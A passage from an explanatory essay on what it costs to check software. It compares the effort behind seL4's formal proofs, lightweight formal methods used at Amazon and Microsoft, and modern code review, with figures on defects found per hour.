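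The proof connects these layers by refinement. A lower layer refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R between states of the two layers. They then had to show that whenever the lower layer can go from state s to state s′, and R pairs s with a higher-layer state σ, the higher layer can go from σ to some state σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds and R pairs the starting states, the lower layer refines the higher one.

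When a program changes a thread's priority, for instance, the C code alters several pointers to unlink the thread from one list and link it into another. The executable specification moves the thread between queues. The proof shows that the altered memory represents the new queues, whatever the lists contained before. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

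Such a step usually relies on invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach. For example, each link in a list has a matching link back, and every reference points to an object of the right type. The team proved over 150 invariants. An invariant about the scheduler's queues needs a proof for the whole kernel, because any other operation might accidentally overwrite a pointer. Invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification.

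The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. The team first tried to remove that assumption by using CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof. The verified kernel crashed because the scripts that arrange the compiled code in memory relied on the behaviour of the previous compiler, GCC. The team then built a tool that compares each compiled function with the meaning of its C source, using a formal model of the ARM processor and two automatic solvers. By 2014 the tool worked for all the originally verified functions at one of GCC's lower optimisation settings, which typically made the kernel 15 to 25 per cent slower. At the usual setting it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

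The parts that must still be trusted include the hardware, the assembly code, the code that manages the processor's caches, and the comparison tool. The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out about 1,200 that run when the machine starts. It does not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

### Five ratios for one kernel

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, including design, documentation and testing. Nearly all of that went into the Haskell prototype, and the C version took two person-months. The correctness proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Of those 11, the first refinement took 8 and the second took 3.

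*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a larger figure of 25 person-years in total for design, writing and verification. This figure seems to include exploratory work that the team later dropped.

| Counted as checking | Person-years | Divided by 2.2 person-years of writing |
|---|---|---|
| The two refinement proofs | 11 | 5 |
| The same, plus specifications, tools and libraries | 20.5 | 9.3 |
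| The 25 person-years, less the writing | 22.8 | 10.4 |
| The 20.5, plus all later proofs up to 2014 | 29 | 13 |
| The team's forecast for another kernel of this kind | 6 | 2.7 |

A ratio of 25 has also appeared in print. Toby Murray (2015), who worked on the proofs, suggested that it might have come from dividing the 25 person-years by the one person-year that a simple teaching kernel is supposed to take. He pointed readers to the 2014 paper as the authoritative source on the effort.

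Checking the kernel took 9 or 10 times as much effort as writing it. A team that already had the tools could expect a ratio nearer 5. The forecast of 2.7 is only the researchers' own estimate, and it assumes that the team would also work faster the second time. All these ratios are slightly low because the 2.2 person-years counted as writing include some testing. Ordinary large projects put about as much effort into checking as into writing.

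### Was it cheaper than conventional high assurance?

Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at EAL6, and conclude that formal verification costs less and gives stronger assurance.

The rule of thumb is weak evidence. Green Hills gave the same figure as an estimate for its own operating system, and that was probably a forecast. An earlier paper on the kernel, *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), put the cost of EAL6 at $10,000 per line, which the 2014 paper calls an embarrassing typo. That typo is very likely the source of the $10,000 estimate that Ganssle attributed to the institute.

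The $362 also implies a low labour cost of about $139,000 per person-year. At Ganssle's $200,000 it becomes about $520, and adding all the later proofs raises it to about $720. None of these figures includes an evaluator's fee or the documents a certificate requires. seL4 therefore looks cheaper than $1,000 per line, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

The claim of stronger assurance has better support. Green Hills also had a proof that its kernel keeps programs apart, but that proof covered a hand-written model of the kernel. Only a careful informal argument connected the model to the code, so the proof could have missed a coding error. A customer who needs a certificate for legal reasons would still have to buy one.

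The researchers' 2014 paper says that verified software costs about twice as much as ordinary good engineering, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later cited the same analysis in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* for a factor of five. The lower figure comes from dividing the 8 person-years forecast for a second kernel by the 4 that a standard formula predicts for 8,700 lines of ordinary code. Dividing the 22.7 person-years that seL4 actually took by the same 4 gives 5.7, so five is the safer figure.

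### Security proofs and changes to the kernel

Because the specification could itself be unsafe, the team then proved that seL4 can enforce integrity, meaning that a program cannot alter data without permission. This proof took only 7.4 person-months, because any property of this kind that holds for the abstract specification automatically holds for the code. The researchers estimate that proving it directly on the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

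Proving confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn data without permission, took 40.7 person-months. The original scheduler specification shows why this was harder. It allowed the kernel to pick any ready thread, so a kernel that picked one thread when a secret bit was 1 and another when it was 0 would have met the specification while leaking the bit to anyone who saw which thread ran.

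The team therefore had to remove from the specification every choice whose outcome a program could see and then repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8, and the confidentiality proofs took 20.4. While doing these proofs, the team found several ways for information to pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most required restrictions on how customers set up the system rather than changes to the code.

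Every change to the kernel can also invalidate part of the proof. The 2014 paper reports several examples.

| Change | Writing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | up to a quarter of a person-month |
| Faster path for common messages | 287 lines of C | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 18–24 person-months |
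| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 12 person-months |

Reply capabilities are single-use tokens that let a program answer a message. Adding them was a small change, but the kernel then had to create and delete tokens in the middle of other operations. Some of the conditions for doing that safely did not hold, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof.

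Counting changed lines would be a poor way to budget for this. Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art", although he thought the upkeep was sustainable and the team usually picked changes that suited the kernel's design. He also noted a saving, since verified code needs no changes to fix implementation bugs.

The largest change so far has been support for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor. According to slides in the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, the change increased the amount of code by about 15 per cent and affected much of the kernel. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original proof, finished the correctness proof for one processor family in 2026, after years of work. Its port of the proof to 64-bit ARM was still under way that July.

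### Proof size and specification size

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues looked for a way to predict the cost of verification. They studied 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof, from six projects drawn from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs. For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions its statement depended on and the lines needed to prove it. Within each project, the number of lines grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions.

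This may be because each operation must be proved to preserve every invariant. In a simplified case, a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants requires 100 such proofs, and one with 20 of each requires 400.

The relationship is of limited use for prediction. It held well in most of the projects only after the researchers excluded definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and nobody can identify those for certain until the proof exists. The multiplier also varied widely between projects. A later study of about 200 articles in the same archive found a good fit in only about 50, though software proofs were prominent among them.

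In the seL4 data, specification size also rose in proportion to code size, and effort in proportion to proof size. If all three relationships held for larger programs, a program with ten times seL4's code and equally interdependent parts would need a proof 100 times as long. Proving its 87,000 lines would take about 1,100 person-years, and the checking-to-writing ratio would rise from 5 to 50. If the same program consisted of ten independent parts, each the size of seL4, the proofs would take 110 person-years plus the work of showing that the parts fit together. The researchers warn that the three studies did not measure quite the same things.

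Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, used the quadratic relationship to criticize a common way of comparing projects. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), a post on his blog, he called lines of proof per line of code "a meaningless metric". His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result has the right length and is in order, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If the specification also requires every number in the result to come from the input, sorting 1, 0, 1 could still give 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to appear as often as it did in the input. Each added requirement makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so by this metric the weakest specification looks best.

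Heiser collected the sizes of several verified systems, in thousands of lines. The last column below divides proof size by the square of specification size, following the suggested quadratic relationship between the two.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
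| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

People guided the first three proofs step by step, while Ironclad's developers used a tool that searches for much of the proof automatically. seL4 has the most lines of proof per line of code. In the last column, seL4 is close to SeKVM, and CertiKOS is the outlier.

Heiser's objection to the simple ratio is sound, but his alternative is less well supported. He helped build the system that looks worst under the usual measure, the sample is tiny, and a line of specification in one language may express much more than a line in another. Matichuk and colleagues studied single lemmas, and the multiplier differed even between projects that used the same proof assistant. CertiKOS also runs on several processors, which makes proofs much harder, while the seL4 proof covers only one.

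Heiser said automatic tools had "a snowball's chance in hell" of verifying anything as complex as seL4 soon. He was referring to solvers like the one used for Ironclad, not to AI systems that write proofs. Researchers have also tried such AI systems on seL4's theorems.

Measuring effort in person-years avoids the problem of counting lines, but the total still depends on how much each specification demands. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof and code. The Yale team behind CertiKOS reported about 2 person-years for its multiprocessor version, which built on an earlier kernel. At Microsoft Research, the IronFleet team spent about 3.7 person-years developing its method and verifying two systems that run across several machines, with roughly 5,000 lines of code and 39,000 of proof. All three totals are well below seL4's 20 person-years,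 partly because the later teams had better tools and partly because they proved different things. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, still describes the breadth and depth of seL4's verification as unrivalled.

### Defects found and defects left

Before the C proof began in earnest, students using the kernel and programmers adapting it for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code compared the result with zero. None of the 144 was a flaw in the algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with those.

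The first refinement led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of which corrected bugs. Together, the two refinements therefore found nearly 400 defects in 11 person-years, or about 50 hours per defect, assuming 160 hours in a person-month. Lucent's inspectors needed about 1.8 hours per defect. Proof is a very slow way to find defects, and the reason to pay for it is that it limits the kinds of defects that can remain.

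Testing had found only a tenth of the known defects in the C code, but the testing was mostly a by-product of other work. A serious test campaign might well have found the fault in the interrupt code.

In a 2017 paper, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues used testing and code review to find 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One system could lose its saved data if the machine crashed while the system was writing a new copy. The researchers also built tests for these parts, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

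Compiler researchers at the University of Utah found the same pattern in CompCert in 2011. They generated random C programs and compared how different compilers handled them. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimiser, while the errors they found in CompCert were in parts that its proof did not cover. After its developers fixed those errors, the researchers found no more wrongly compiled code in about six years of processor time spent on testing.

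seL4's own security fixes have come from outside the proof too. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a crash on ARM machines with several processors, a configuration that nobody had verified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another, in unverified support for virtual machines on Intel-type processors, which had been there since version 4.0.0.

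Two faults that the maintainers fixed in July 2026 were more serious for the proof because they affected verified configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough rights could ask an older ARM version of the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version had the fault.

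The second fault allowed one thread to overwrite a processor register that another was using. The theorems were still correct, because the proof had assumed that cache maintenance and the thread-switching code worked properly. The 2014 paper listed both assumptions and said that the team relied on traditional testing for the cache operations.

For the next release, 17.0.0, the maintainers audited the unproved code in verified configurations. They also fixed problems in unverified configurations and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

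## Lightweight formal methods in large companies, 2000 to 2026

Few companies can spend nine or ten times as much effort checking a program as writing it, especially if the program changes every week. Lightweight formal methods save effort by giving up the full proof. Engineers check a simplified model of the design, or they check the real code only for certain errors or on a limited set of runs. Microsoft and Amazon have described their use of these methods in detail, and Amazon's accounts contain enough figures to estimate the cost.

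### Two processes and a lock

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports any state that breaks a stated rule. Suppose two processes, A and B, must never write to a file at the same time. They share a variable called `lock`, which starts at 0, and each repeats three steps:

```
wait:   if lock == 0, go to claim
claim:  set lock to 1, go to write
write:  write to the file, set lock to 0, go to wait
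```

A state of this model consists of A's step, B's step and the value of `lock`, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The checker starts with both processes waiting, tries every move that either could make next, and repeats this from each new state. The ninth state it reaches has both processes writing. It then prints the shortest route to that state:

1. A sees that `lock` is 0 and moves to `claim`.
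2. B sees that `lock` is still 0 and moves to `claim`.
3. A sets `lock` to 1 and moves to `write`.
4. B sets `lock` to 1 and moves to `write`.

An ordinary test would rarely catch this, because B has to act in the brief gap between A's first two steps. The usual fix is to combine `wait` and `claim` into one step that nothing can interrupt. The model then has only three reachable states, and the checker can visit them all.

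The result applies only to the model, so the bug returns if a programmer codes the combined step as two separate ones. It also applies only to two processes. With 20, the original design has about 7 billion combinations, so engineers usually check a few processes and assume that more would behave the same way. The checker also finds only violations of the rules it is given. In the repaired design, A could keep retaking the lock while B waited forever, which would not violate a rule against writing at the same time.

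### Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft applied model checking to finished code. Device drivers, the programs that let Windows use hardware such as printers, often run inside the kernel. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reported that driver bugs caused 85 per cent of Windows XP crashes, and attributed this partly to the complicated rules for calling the kernel. The SLAM research project, which began in early 2000 according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004), led to a tool that checks drivers against those rules.

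The tool builds its own model from the driver's code. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if `n > 0` and later releases it if `n > 0`, without changing `n` in between. The first model records only whether the driver holds the lock, so it allows a run that acquires the lock and skips the release. The tool compares this run with the code and finds that `n > 0` cannot be true the first time and false the second. It adds that fact to the model, which rules the run out, and checks again. It repeats this until it finds a real error, proves that the driver obeys the rule, or stops without a result.

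In 2010 Microsoft reported that a new version of its Static Driver Verifier had cut false alarms from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent for one class of drivers, and that the rate for another class was under 0.05 per cent. The first improvement reduced the number of reports a developer had to read for each real defect only from about 1.35 to 1.04. As at Coverity, the gain in trust probably mattered more, particularly as Microsoft was making the tool a compulsory check for Windows 7 drivers. The tool checks only how a driver uses the kernel, so a printer driver that passes can still print the wrong page.

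### TLA+ at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, began checking designs in 2011 with TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport and based on set theory and logic. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) explain in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that subtle errors were surviving design reviews, code reviews and stress tests. To win over colleagues, the engineers called TLA+ "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the word "formal".

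Amazon's first big success with TLA+ was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath had already tested its replication design by simulating lost and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps.

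If only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps. A model checker can cover them all because many of them lead to the same state, which it needs to explore only once. Rath was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found the bug.

Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, provided a better test of the method by specifying an algorithm with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. Learning TLA+ and writing the specification took him two weeks, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's fix, which had passed review, did not work. In another case, two engineers wrote quite different specifications of one algorithm and both found the same bug.

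The article lists six specifications, of 102 to 939 lines, that together exposed at least 11 bugs, including one in a proposed fix. Engineers generally needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results. If each specification took that long, finding a bug took roughly 45 to 65 hours. One specification missed a bug that could leave a process waiting forever, because engineers had not set the checker to look for bugs of that kind.

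Newcombe and colleagues also admit they don't know whether their code matches the designs they checked. TLA+ could not predict some overloads either. For instance, a short slowdown can make customers' programs resend their requests, which slows the servers further. The service can become effectively unavailable even though no step in the design is wrong.

Intel reported in the TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* that engineers had checked some areas of its processors before detailed design, and that only one bug in those areas had turned up in finished chips. The engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that one piece of logic would never interact with certain others.

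### Testing a storage system against a simple model

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the actual code of ShardStore, a program that stores customers' data on disks in S3, Amazon's storage service. ShardStore was already handling hundreds of petabytes, and engineers were changing it constantly.

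The team used property-based testing, in which a tool generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. For each main component they wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. ShardStore's real index is an elaborate tree on disk, but its reference model is a simple table in memory. The tool runs the same random operations on both and compares them after each one. For example, it might store the value 80 under key 5, move data around to free disk space, restart the program and look up key 5. Moving data and restarting don't change the model, so it still returns 80, and the real index must do the same.

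Purely random inputs would test very little. If a test stores values under 50 random 32-bit keys and then asks for another random key, it has about a 1 in 86 million chance of asking for one it has stored. The tool therefore favours keys it has already used, and sizes close to a disk page, where bugs are common. When a test fails, the tool shortens the sequence of operations. It reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including 9 crashes, to 6 operations, including one crash.

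The tests also simulate power cuts. A crash may lose recent writes, but not those the program had reported as safely stored. One developer found such a bug before submitting his change for review. ShardStore marks the start of each block of data with two special bytes and puts a random identifier at both ends of the block. In the failing test, a crash erased the last bytes of one block's closing identifier, and the program later wrote a new block in that place. The lost bytes happened to match the new block's two special bytes, so the damaged block looked intact, and the routine that frees disk space skipped over the new block and lost it.

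For errors that depend on the order in which threads run, the engineers used two model checkers on the code. One tries every order but can handle only small pieces of code. The other tries random orders in tests that can exceed a million steps. The engineers found no effective automatic way to check how the code handles crashes that happen while several operations overlap.

These checks stopped 16 issues from reaching customers, though two were faults in the reference models. The count leaves out other bugs that the developers said they had caught on their own machines. A human reviewer found at least one bug that the checks had missed because every test used such a large cache that the faulty code never ran.

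ShardStore had 44,048 lines of code and 19,540 lines of ordinary tests. The models added 450 lines and the checks 8,422. Two experts worked for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 person-months. At Ganssle's $20 to $40 per line and $200,000 per person-year, ordinary firmware of ShardStore's size would take about 4.4 to 8.8 person-years. The new checks would have added about 20 to 40 per cent to that effort, on top of ordinary testing. Ganssle's price per line may not apply to cloud software, so this estimate is rough.

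ShardStore's engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, took over most of the upkeep of its models and checks. They were the last to edit 18 per cent of the lines. The models are in the same language as the program, and the engineers also use them in ordinary tests, so they have a reason to keep the models up to date.

### Bounded proofs of C code

Another Amazon group proved limited facts about a widely used C library. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes their use of CBMC, a tool that turns a function into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input makes the function break a rule. If a solver finds a solution, the engineers get a failing case. If it shows that none exists, the function follows the rule for every input the proof allows.

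To keep the formula finite, the engineers limit how many times each loop repeats, and sometimes how large the data can be. CBMC can check that the loop limit is high enough for all allowed inputs, but a limit on data size leaves larger inputs unchecked.

The proofs rule out errors such as arithmetic overflow and reading outside an array. Like Bentley's binary search, the library had overflow bugs that tests had missed. On a 32-bit machine, a list of 2³⁰ 64-byte items needs 2³⁶ bytes, but the multiplication wraps round to zero. The library could then reserve far too little memory for a list that it treats as valid.

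One engineer and two interns verified 171 functions in 24 weeks and found 83 issues, of which they rated 2 as high severity, 31 as medium and 50 as low. That is at most about 35 hours of work per issue, or 87 per issue of medium or high severity, assuming both interns worked throughout. The developers accepted every fix, no doubt partly because the verification team wrote the patches.

The Amazon group had become faster. An expert took two months to verify 700 lines of firmware, but a new member later verified 1,500 lines of an embedded operating system in a month. The refinement proofs of seL4 covered only about 66 lines per person-month, but they established much more than the Amazon proofs, which mostly showed only that the code avoids certain errors.

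Upkeep is easier because the proofs look like the unit tests that developers already write, and the system reruns them whenever someone proposes a change. The median proof takes 88 seconds. During the project, the developers added 89 contracts to their own functions, stating what must be true before and after each function runs. Chong and colleagues still listed long-term maintenance as an open problem, because the verification team would eventually move on. *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, a talk abstract by Tuttle, is somewhat encouraging because it reports that more than 20 developers on three Amazon teams had written over 800 such proofs, and that the company's systems checked up to 6,000 a day.

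### Cheap per line, but not per defect

The Amazon records suggest that lightweight methods do not find defects more cheaply than a full proof does.

| Record | What the team checked | Person-hours per defect |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, six TLA+ specifications | Designs | about 45–65 |
| Amazon, C library | Code, for certain errors | up to 35 |
| Amazon, ShardStore | Code, on random runs | about 210 |
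| seL4, refinement proofs | Code and design, fully | about 50 |

The ShardStore figure is high partly because it includes building the tools and leaves out the bugs that developers caught themselves. ShardStore's defects were also much more serious, since most could have lost or corrupted customers' data, while most of those in seL4's C code were slips such as typing errors.

Lightweight checking takes less effort per line than full proof. ShardStore's checks took about 0.04 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.3 for seL4's refinement proofs, or 2.4 including specifications and tools. A company can therefore check a much larger program for the same money if it accepts that the checks will miss some bugs.

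None of the Amazon accounts includes a control group, such as a second team that spent the same hours on ordinary testing. Munteanu's rediscovery of a known bug comes closest to a comparison. Newcombe and colleagues had already tried hard to find their bugs, but their claim that they would not have found them any other way is still a judgement. The people reporting the benefits also did the work, and a team that soon abandoned TLA+ would have had little reason to publish.

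A wider survey has similar gaps. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) identified 65 candidates from the literature and a questionnaire, and list 32 in their main table. They included only systems that were both verified and deployed, so abandoned projects are missing. For commercial systems, they often had to rely on the developers' documents or interviews with them. They could give the effort for only 24 of the 32 systems.

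The effort they report varies enormously:

| System | Lines of code | Person-years | Person-years per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | 250,000 | over 50 | over 0.2 |
| Software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station | 150,000 | 250 | 1.7 |
| Part of Amazon's s2n encryption library | 700 | over 3 | over 4 |

The projects used different tools in different decades, proved different properties and may have counted different work as verification, so the table is a poor basis for a budget. It does show that companies have verified large programs.

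### Faster code and easier languages

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) gives a less favorable account of training than Amazon's 2015 article. It reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. The engineers who learned it in two to three weeks, as described in the 2015 article, were probably keen early users. Since 2019 Amazon has been developing P, a language in which engineers describe a system as machines that send each other messages, which is closer to how they already think about their services. Amazon used P to check the design when S3 began to guarantee that a customer reading a file always gets the latest version.

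In 2023 Amazon also built a tool that checks the logs of running systems against their P specifications. This partly addresses the doubt about whether the code matches the design, but it covers only behaviour that has occurred. Amazon has turned to simulation for overloads caused by repeated requests.

Some of the benefit has come from faster code. While modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines, engineers saw that they could cut the exchange from two network round trips to 1.5. Experienced engineers would normally hesitate to remove messages from such a protocol, but a checker can show whether the shorter version is still safe. Amazon also sped up RSA encryption on one of its processors by up to 94 per cent, which nearly halves the time per operation, and used a proof assistant to show that this small piece of optimised code was correct. Such speedups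 apply every time the code runs, so they could justify the checking even if it never found a bug.

Brooker and Desai expected language models to help developers write models and specifications, as they already did with unit tests. That could shorten the weeks of learning, which they call a main barrier to adoption. Someone would still have to read the result and check that it describes the right system. At 200 lines an hour, the 939-line DynamoDB specification would take about five hours to read, though TLA+ is denser than ordinary code. Reading all of ShardStore would take about 220 hours, while reading its 450 lines of reference models would take just over two. Experts wrote the first versions of those models, yet two of the 16 issues were faults in the models.

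## Code review before merging, 2008 to 2022

Most software companies and open-source projects now ask a colleague to read a change before they merge it into the shared code. This takes perhaps a tenth of developers' time, much less than formal inspection or testing. Most changes reviewers ask for make the code easier to maintain and do not affect whether it works. However, a human reviewer caught a bug in ShardStore that Amazon's automatic checks had missed.

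### From the meeting to the pull request

Fagan's method needed several people in one room. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, cites Votta's finding that scheduling wasted 20 per cent of the time between the start and end of an inspection. Open-source developers, who often lived in different countries, could not hold meetings. *Modern Code Review* (2018), by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, reports that most large open-source projects reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s. Web tools then replaced email. GitHub, which opened in 2008, called a proposed change a pull request. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists other names, such as "changelist" at Google and "diff" at Facebook.

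A developer who wants to fix the overflow in Bentley's binary search edits the line in her own copy of the code, writes a sentence explaining why, and opens a pull request. The review tool shows the old and new lines together, while automatic tests and static analysers run and post their results. She picks a reviewer, or the tool suggests someone who has recently worked on the file. The reviewer comments on particular lines, perhaps asking whether the same sum appears elsewhere. She replies or uploads a new version, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves and she merges the change. The two can work at different times.

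The rules for approval vary. At Google, an owner of the affected code must approve the change, and somebody must check that it follows the company's conventions for the programming language. One person can often do both. Microsoft's tool, CodeFlow, let authors merge without approval.

### The cost of a review

Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes that Google's developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change was 24 lines long, and over 10 per cent altered a single line. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with 15 to 20 hours in an earlier study of projects at AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS. Lucent's inspectors typically waited about 10 working days for the inspection meeting alone.

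Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code, according to the researchers' estimate from activity logs. That is 8 per cent of a 40-hour week. If the rest of the week counts as writing, the ratio of checking to writing is about 0.09, compared with 0.4 for the inspections at Aetna. With about 25,000 developers and 20,000 changes each working day, reviewing took roughly 50 minutes per change.

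*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gives a figure of six hours a week for reviewing at Microsoft, which would raise the ratio to 0.18. But the figure comes from a 2013 survey by Bosu and Carver. This is probably the same survey from which Sadowski and colleagues quote 6.4 hours, as reported by open-source developers themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about Microsoft.

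These hours don't include the time a change spends waiting. Czerwonka and colleagues report a median time to approval of about a day, and note that the longer a review takes, the harder it is for the author to return to the change without introducing new defects. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies two delays, one before the first response and one between approval and merging. Smaller changes tended to get a first response sooner. The second delay is mostly avoidable, because a tool can merge a change as soon as a reviewer approves it.

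### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft expected from review with what they got. They watched 17 developers review code and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveys, 44 per cent ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The researchers classified 570 comments from 200 discussions. Only 78 comments (14 per cent) were about defects, mostly small slips in logic such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement. Another 165 (29 per cent) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts.

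The sample may undercount defects because it included only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out an obvious bug and the author fixed it without replying, the researchers would not have counted it.

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had already found a similar split in review meetings. They studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by students, and sorted the findings into functional defects, which can make the program fail, and evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change. The proportion of functional defects is fairly similar across several studies:

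| Record | What the researchers counted | Share that were functional defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 1994–95 | Issues in inspections, without false positives | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Issues in review meetings, without false positives | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | The same | 15% |
| Two open-source projects | Changes made because of a review | about 25% |
| Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird | All comments | 14% |
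| Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues | All comments | about 15% |

The open-source figure comes from *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified over 1,400 changes. The Microsoft shares are lower partly because the comments include questions and answers. If the total includes only comments about defects and code improvements, Bacchelli and Bird's 14 per cent becomes 32 per cent.

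Evolvability defects are worth fixing in code that will last. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe two experiments in which developers worked on two versions of a program that did the same thing, one better structured than the other. Changes and repairs to the poorly structured version took 28 to 36 per cent longer. Tools can find some of the defects that reviewers raise, though. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about a study of seven open-source projects, reports that tools could accurately detect 38 per cent of them.

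The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* overstates the evidence, because the share of comments that identify defects doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers find. If 15 of 100 comments on a program identify real defects, the reviewers found 75 per cent of the defects if the program had 20, but 7.5 per cent if it had 200. In a critique of the paper, the blog Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book for a detection rate of 60 per cent in exchange for 15 per cent more time. The book predates most companies' use of the new tools, so the figure may not apply to quick reviews by one person.

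Sadowski and colleagues asked Google developers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed, and only 2 of the 44 who answered said the reviewer had found a bug. At 50 minutes of review per change, that is about 18 hours per bug, ten times as long as Lucent's inspectors took. With only two such answers, the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Google's tests and analysers had removed some of the easier bugs before review.

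Reviewers miss things mainly because they do not know the code well enough. Programmers in the Microsoft survey said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Czerwonka and colleagues report that programmers considered 33 per cent of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and 67 per cent by the reviewer's third review of it. A team can therefore get more from review by sending changes to reviewers who know the code, but those reviewers have limited time.

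### Does reviewed code have fewer defects?

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined whether code review affected the finished software. They studied four releases of three large open-source systems: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images and graphics. For each component, they calculated the share of changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

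Their counts allow a simple comparison:

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Share of these with later defects | Other components | Share of these with later defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 1,201 | 18% | 138 | 23% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 1,175 | 11% | 162 | 35% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 8 | 13% | 162 | 9% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 125 | 16% | 93 | 4% |

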